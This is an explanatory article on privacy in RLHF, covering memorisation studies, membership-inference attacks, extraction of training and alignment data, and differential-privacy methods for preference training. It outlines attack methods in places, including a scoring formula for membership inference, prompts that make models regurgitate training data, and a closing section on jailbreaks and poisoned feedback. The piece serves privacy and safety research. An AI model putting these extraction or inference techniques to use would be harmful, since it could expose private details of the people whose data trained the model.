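In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (2024), Pappu, Porter and colleagues followed training data through each stage of RLHF. They trained a small Google model, Gemini Nano-1, to complete Python programs, some of which contained invented file paths with people's names. They then gave the model the beginning of a training example. They counted the example as memorised if the model wrote a near copy of the rest but a control model that hadn't trained on it did not. The control matters because any competent model can guess the next line of some programs.

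When the researchers fine-tuned the model directly on the examples, it memorised 17.6% of the ordinary programs and reproduced the invented paths half the time. When they used the examples to train the reward model instead, the final language model memorised 0.9% of the ordinary programs and none of the paths. The reward model gives the language model only a score for each answer, which carries little information about the wording of the examples.

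Training directly on comparisons removes this bottleneck. The researchers tested identity preference optimisation, a close relative of DPO, on two Gemma models, which memorised 18.2% and 19.5% of the ordinary programs. That is about twenty times the rate for the model trained with RLHF, although the comparison isn't exact because that was a different model. For the file paths, the rate was only 0.6%.

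A membership inference study found a similar difference. Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, compared the trained model with a reference model, such as the model before preference training. For each pair of answers, they calculated

score = (trained probability / reference probability, for the preferred answer) − (the same ratio for the rejected answer)

If training tripled the preferred answer's probability and halved the rejected one's, the score would be 2.5. A pair the model had not been trained on would usually score closer to zero.

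Feng and colleagues measured the attack by its AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen training record scores higher than a randomly chosen record from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. For Mistral-7B trained on answers from a programming forum, the AUROC was 0.93 with DPO and 0.52 with PPO. The PPO model also had a higher average reward, so the extra privacy didn't reduce quality in this test. The attack on the DPO model reached only 0.56 on the easier task of writing positive film reviews. Feng and colleagues suggest that the model could already do this task well, so training required little fitting to individual examples.

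An AUROC of 0.52 doesn't guarantee that everyone is safe. The attack could be slightly better than guessing for every record, or it could completely expose 4% of the training records and be useless on the rest, since 0.04 × 1 + 0.96 × 0.5 = 0.52. The attack requires the probabilities that both models assign to an answer, so it mainly threatens open models.

The reward model may be more revealing than the chatbot. Pappu and colleagues found that reward models trained on the file-path examples gave clearly different scores to the preferred and rejected ones, while a reward model not trained on them gave the two almost the same scores. Someone able to query a company's reward model might use these differences to infer what was in its training data.

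### Training a model to withhold private details

Developers could also use preference training to discourage leaks. Yang, Liu and Li (2026), in *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization*, added artificial comparisons to ordinary DPO data. In each one, the preferred answer withheld an invented identifier and the rejected answer disclosed it. They added 269, 538 or 1,076 of these privacy comparisons to 1,000 about helpfulness and harmlessness.

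On a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, the AUROC of a membership inference attack fell from 0.80 to around 0.6 with all three amounts. However, the reduction wasn't consistent when the researchers looked at the helpfulness, harmlessness and privacy comparisons separately. The privacy comparisons closely resemble one another, so training on some of them may make the others look like training data too. That would lower the attack's overall score without giving the ordinary comparisons much protection.

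Their other measure was the probability that the model gave to the hidden part of each identifier. This fell from about one in 1,600 per token without the privacy comparisons to about one in 70 trillion with the largest number of them. But the first model had never trained on the identifiers, so there was no memorised data to remove. The drop shows that DPO can suppress particular strings that developers have listed in advance, which isn't much help with secrets they don't know are in the data. Extreme suppression might even help an attacker identify the listed strings, because the attack by Feng and colleagues recognises rejected answers by their unusually low probability.

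The effect on safety is unclear. In a smaller model, the share of harmlessness comparisons on which the model favoured the better answer fell from 46.1% to 42.7% as the researchers added privacy data. In the larger model, it went from 44.4% to 48.9% with the most privacy data, but results varied a lot between runs. All these figures are worse than guessing, so we can infer little from them about how a model with good refusals would respond. Yang and colleagues describe the method as a way to study such trade-offs and say it gives no formal guarantee.

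### What refusal training hides

Refusal training makes some answers less likely without deleting the knowledge behind them, and the same seems to be true of memorised text. In *Scalable extraction of training data from (production) language models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed that an unusual prompt could make a chatbot repeat its training data, which it rarely did in ordinary use, by disrupting its normal way of replying. A provider can block such a prompt, but that doesn't remove the memorised text from the model's weights.

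In later work on code completion, Pappu and colleagues tested whether a model still reproduced memorised text after reinforcement learning. They began with 319 programs that the model had memorised during fine-tuning. After reinforcement learning on other data, it still reproduced between 43% and 47% of them. The abstract's claim that most memorised examples survive slightly overstates this result. The rate at which the model reproduced the invented file paths depended much more on the KL penalty. It was 54.8% before reinforcement learning. Afterwards, it was the same with a KL coefficient of 0.5, 46.8% with 0.1 and 12.6% with 0.005.

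The KL penalty therefore helps preserve whatever the base model has memorised. Weakening it reduces how much of it the model repeats, but the experiment can't show whether the memorised text is gone. The researchers always took the model's most probable next token, so memorised text that had become the second most likely continuation would have looked forgotten.

In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) found that a model can also repeat the data used to turn it into an assistant. They had open models write the user's side of a conversation, a format the models had learned only late in training. The results were often very close to real training examples. In one case, OLMo 2 13B produced a maths question from its fine-tuning data with the same numbers and correct answer but different wrong options.

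That pair had a similarity of 0.70 when compared by spelling, below the usual memorisation threshold of 0.9, but 0.99 when a separate model compared their meaning. Barbero and colleagues estimate that matching by spelling misses at least nine tenths of what someone can extract. Even a reworded version of the man's question could reveal that Ana has bipolar disorder. But similar meaning is weaker evidence of memorisation than a near copy, because a model that has learned what users typically ask may produce something close to a real question by chance. The researchers also chose their threshold by hand and, unlike in the code-completion study, had no control model for this part of the work.

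### How differential privacy limits one record

Tests like these can find leaks but can't rule them out. Differential privacy instead limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. Take two datasets that are identical except for one record. A training method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set of possible results E,

P(result in E with the first dataset) ≤ e^ε × P(result in E with the second) + δ

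and the same holds with the datasets swapped. The probabilities come from randomness that the method adds on purpose. A smaller epsilon (ε) gives more privacy. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for cases where the limit fails, often one in 100,000, and when it is zero the method is ε-differentially private.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a conversation was in the training data. With an epsilon of 1 and a delta of 0, nothing they learn from the model can raise this above 73%, because the odds can grow by at most a factor of e, or about 2.72. The limit is 52.5% with an epsilon of 0.1 and 99.3% with an epsilon of 5.

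The guarantee usually covers each record separately. If someone contributes ten records, each protected with an epsilon of 1, the guarantee for that person has an epsilon of 10.

### Flipping labels at random

The simplest way to apply differential privacy to a comparison is randomised response. Before sending a choice to the company, the rater's device keeps it with probability e^ε / (e^ε + 1) and otherwise reverses it. With ε = 1, the device keeps the choice 73.1% of the time and reverses it 26.9% of the time. The company never learns which choices were reversed, so it can't leak the true ones.

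The noise pulls every result towards an even split:

reported share = 0.5 + (0.731 − 0.269) × (true share − 0.5)

If 80% of people prefer answer A, about 64% of the reported labels will favour it, because the noise shrinks the distance from an even split to 0.462 of its original size. The company can correct for this by dividing the measured distance by 0.462, but that also enlarges the random error. Random error falls with the square root of the number of comparisons, so for evenly matched answers, getting the same precision takes about 1/0.462², or 4.7, times as many comparisons, or 470,000 instead of 100,000. For the 80% case the factor is about 6.8, because the noise also makes a fairly predictable choice less predictable.

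Randomised response protects the label and not the text. The company still receives the prompt and both answers, so it does nothing for Ana.

Randomised response protects raters, but the protection weakens as they make more comparisons. In the earlier example of guessing a rater's politics from ten comparisons, one side chose a certain kind of answer 70% of the time and the other 30%. Randomised response with an epsilon of 1 changes the reported rates to about 59% and 41%, so ten comparisons reveal much less. But if a rater makes 100 comparisons and 59 of the reported answers are the kind one side favours, the odds that the rater is on that side are still more than 800 to 1.

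In *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025) prove that n comparisons with randomised labels are about as useful for RLHF as (e^ε − 1)² / (e^ε + 1)² × n ordinary ones, so a developer needs about 4.7 times as many when epsilon is 1. They call the approach local because the labels are randomised before the data reaches the developer. Their lower bound shows that, for strong privacy, no other method with local label privacy can improve on how their error depends on epsilon and n.

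The researchers tested the method on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, using 38,821 comparisons about helpfulness. The table combines their win rates with the effect of the noise, calculated from the formula.

| Epsilon | True label kept | Comparisons needed for the same precision | What 38,821 comparisons are worth | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 401 times as many | 97 | 53.0% |
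| 0.5 | 62.2% | 16.7 times as many | 2,300 | 55.4% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 4.7 times as many | 8,300 | Not tested |
| 2 | 88.1% | 1.7 times as many | 22,500 | 60.7% |

The model scored 53.8% before preference training, so with an epsilon of 0.1 it learned nothing useful, as expected from the equivalent of 97 comparisons. Ordinary DPO without privacy scored 70.4%. The noise probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 70.4% and 60.7%, because the private method also deliberately underestimates uncertain rewards. Wu and colleagues didn't report results for their method without noise, which would have separated the two effects.

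### Adding noise only to the reward model

To protect the text as well, a developer can add noise during training. The standard method calculates the gradient for each example, shortens any gradient above a fixed length, averages them and adds random noise before updating the weights. Shortening the gradients limits how much one example can influence the model, and the noise hides the influence that remains. The developer still sees the original conversations, so this protects people from later users of the model, but not from the developer's staff or a breach of its files.

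Differential privacy works badly when applied directly to the language model, according to *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026). DPO and PPO both use the gradient of an answer's log-probability, which equals the gradient of its probability divided by the probability itself. This gradient can be very large for a very unlikely answer, so private training often has to shorten it, which distorts the direction of learning.

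Cho and Sun therefore add noise only when training the reward model. Their reward model is a frozen language model with one trainable layer on top, and its gradients can't exceed a known length. Once the reward model is private, anything the developer does with it is private too, provided later steps don't use the original data again. This property, called post-processing, holds for a step that turns the reward model into a policy because every set of possible policies corresponds to a set of possible reward models, which the privacy inequality already covers.

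They measure the cost as the gap between the resulting policy and the best one, counting both reward and the KL penalty. With n comparisons, d features in the reward model, and η for the reciprocal of the KL coefficient, the gap is at most about

ηd/n + ηd/(n²ε²)

ignoring constants and logarithms. The first term is the ordinary error from having limited data, and the second is the price of privacy. Dividing the second by the first gives 1/(nε²), so the relative price falls as the dataset grows. With 32,000 comparisons and an epsilon of 0.5, it is one part in 8,000. With local label privacy, by contrast, the developer needs the same multiple of the data however large the dataset is.

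They also prove that, with η fixed, every method with this kind of privacy has a worst-case gap of at least about

the larger of d/n and min(1/(nε), d/(n²ε²))

The two bounds match when n is above roughly d/ε, so no method can achieve a much better rate under the same assumptions. One assumption is that a linear function of the model's features can represent people's true preferences exactly, which is unlikely to be true for a real chatbot.

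Cho and Sun tested the method by training on 32,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, using Gemma-2B-IT. The table shows how often each method favoured the answer people preferred in 8,000 other comparisons.

| Method | Epsilon 0.5 | Epsilon 1 | Epsilon 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in DPO | 51.9% | 51.9% | 52.0% |
| Noise in both the reward model and the policy | 53.0% | 52.9% | 52.8% |
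| Noise in the reward model only | 58.9% | 59.4% | 59.7% |

The last row is clearly better, but it scores the reward model's judgments, while the other rows score the probability the language model assigns to each answer. A good reward model doesn't guarantee that the final system writes better answers. The experiment also has no version without differential privacy, so it can't show how much differential privacy reduced accuracy. Accuracy hardly changes with epsilon, which suggests that something else limits it. Cho and Sun think the limit is the frozen model, since the single trainable layer has only 2,049 parameters.

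In simulations with a strong KL penalty and 1,000 comparisons, their method did worse than the starting policy in 6.7% of runs, while private DPO did worse in every run. With a weak KL penalty and 100 comparisons, private DPO outperformed their method.

### Prompts used to train the policy

The post-processing argument fails if the developer uses private prompts in the last stage of RLHF. In Cho and Sun's Gemma experiment, a public model writes several answers to each new prompt and the private reward model picks one. This avoids the problem because it doesn't involve training a policy. In ordinary RLHF, PPO needs many prompts, which may come from customers, as most of InstructGPT's did.

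Pappu and colleagues found that models memorised less than 0.5% of the prompts used in reinforcement learning, even after 70 passes through them, and less than 1% in tests with a larger model. These rates are low, but 0.5% of a million prompts is still 5,000. The researchers counted only near copies, so they may have missed prompts that the model would repeat in other words.

More worryingly, Barbero and colleagues found that Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained with PPO on maths questions, could reproduce some of those questions word for word. Many of the training prompts became more probable after reinforcement learning, in some cases rising from about one in 100 billion to one in 100,000. This surprised the researchers, because PPO rewards the answers and doesn't directly train the model to write the questions.

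Policy prompts may therefore be unsafe. A developer could use only public or invented prompts, though these may not resemble what users ask. The developer could also add noise to policy training, but would then have to either divide the data between the two stages or accept a larger total epsilon. The demonstrations used to build the base model need the same care, since the code-completion model memorised far more from direct fine-tuning than from any other stage.

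Picking the best of several answers avoids these problems but refuses less reliably when the public model rarely refuses. In one of Cho and Sun's examples, a user asks for a businessman's phone number. The reward model picked an invented number when given two or four answers, and a refusal when given eight or more. If a jailbreak cuts the public model's refusal rate to 1%, a set of 32 answers will include a refusal only 28% of the time.

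### Privacy noise and rare attacks

Differential privacy may also make it harder to teach a model to refuse unusual attacks, because it limits the influence of rare examples. Suppose that without any example of a certain jailbreak, training has a 1% chance of producing a model that refuses it. With an epsilon of 1 and a delta of 0, one example can raise that chance to at most 2.7%, two to 7.4%, three to 20% and four to 55%. Real training may fall well short of these limits. One user's report of a new jailbreak therefore can't reliably teach the model to refuse it, although the same limit also applies to the effect of a single piece of poisoned feedback.

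The proof of Cho and Sun's lower bound uses a similar situation, comparing two cases that differ only in which answer is best for one rare kind of prompt. A private method can't respond strongly to the few records that distinguish them. But the measured gap is an average over all prompts, so a model could do very well on it and still comply with a rare attack.

The damage may be small if refusals learned from common attacks also work on rare ones. Developers can leave the noise out when they train on attacks written by their own testers, since these needn't contain anyone's private information. Attacks that appear only in real conversations are harder to handle. Rewriting such a conversation as a synthetic example removes the obvious personal details, but the example still depends on the original record, so training on it without noise would lose the formal privacy guarantee.

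Cho and Sun tested ordinary preference comparisons, while Wu and colleagues tested helpfulness. Neither group attacked the trained model, so their experiments don't measure this effect. A direct test would include several jailbreaks in the training data, each with a different number of examples, train the same model at several values of epsilon, and compare how often each jailbreak still works.
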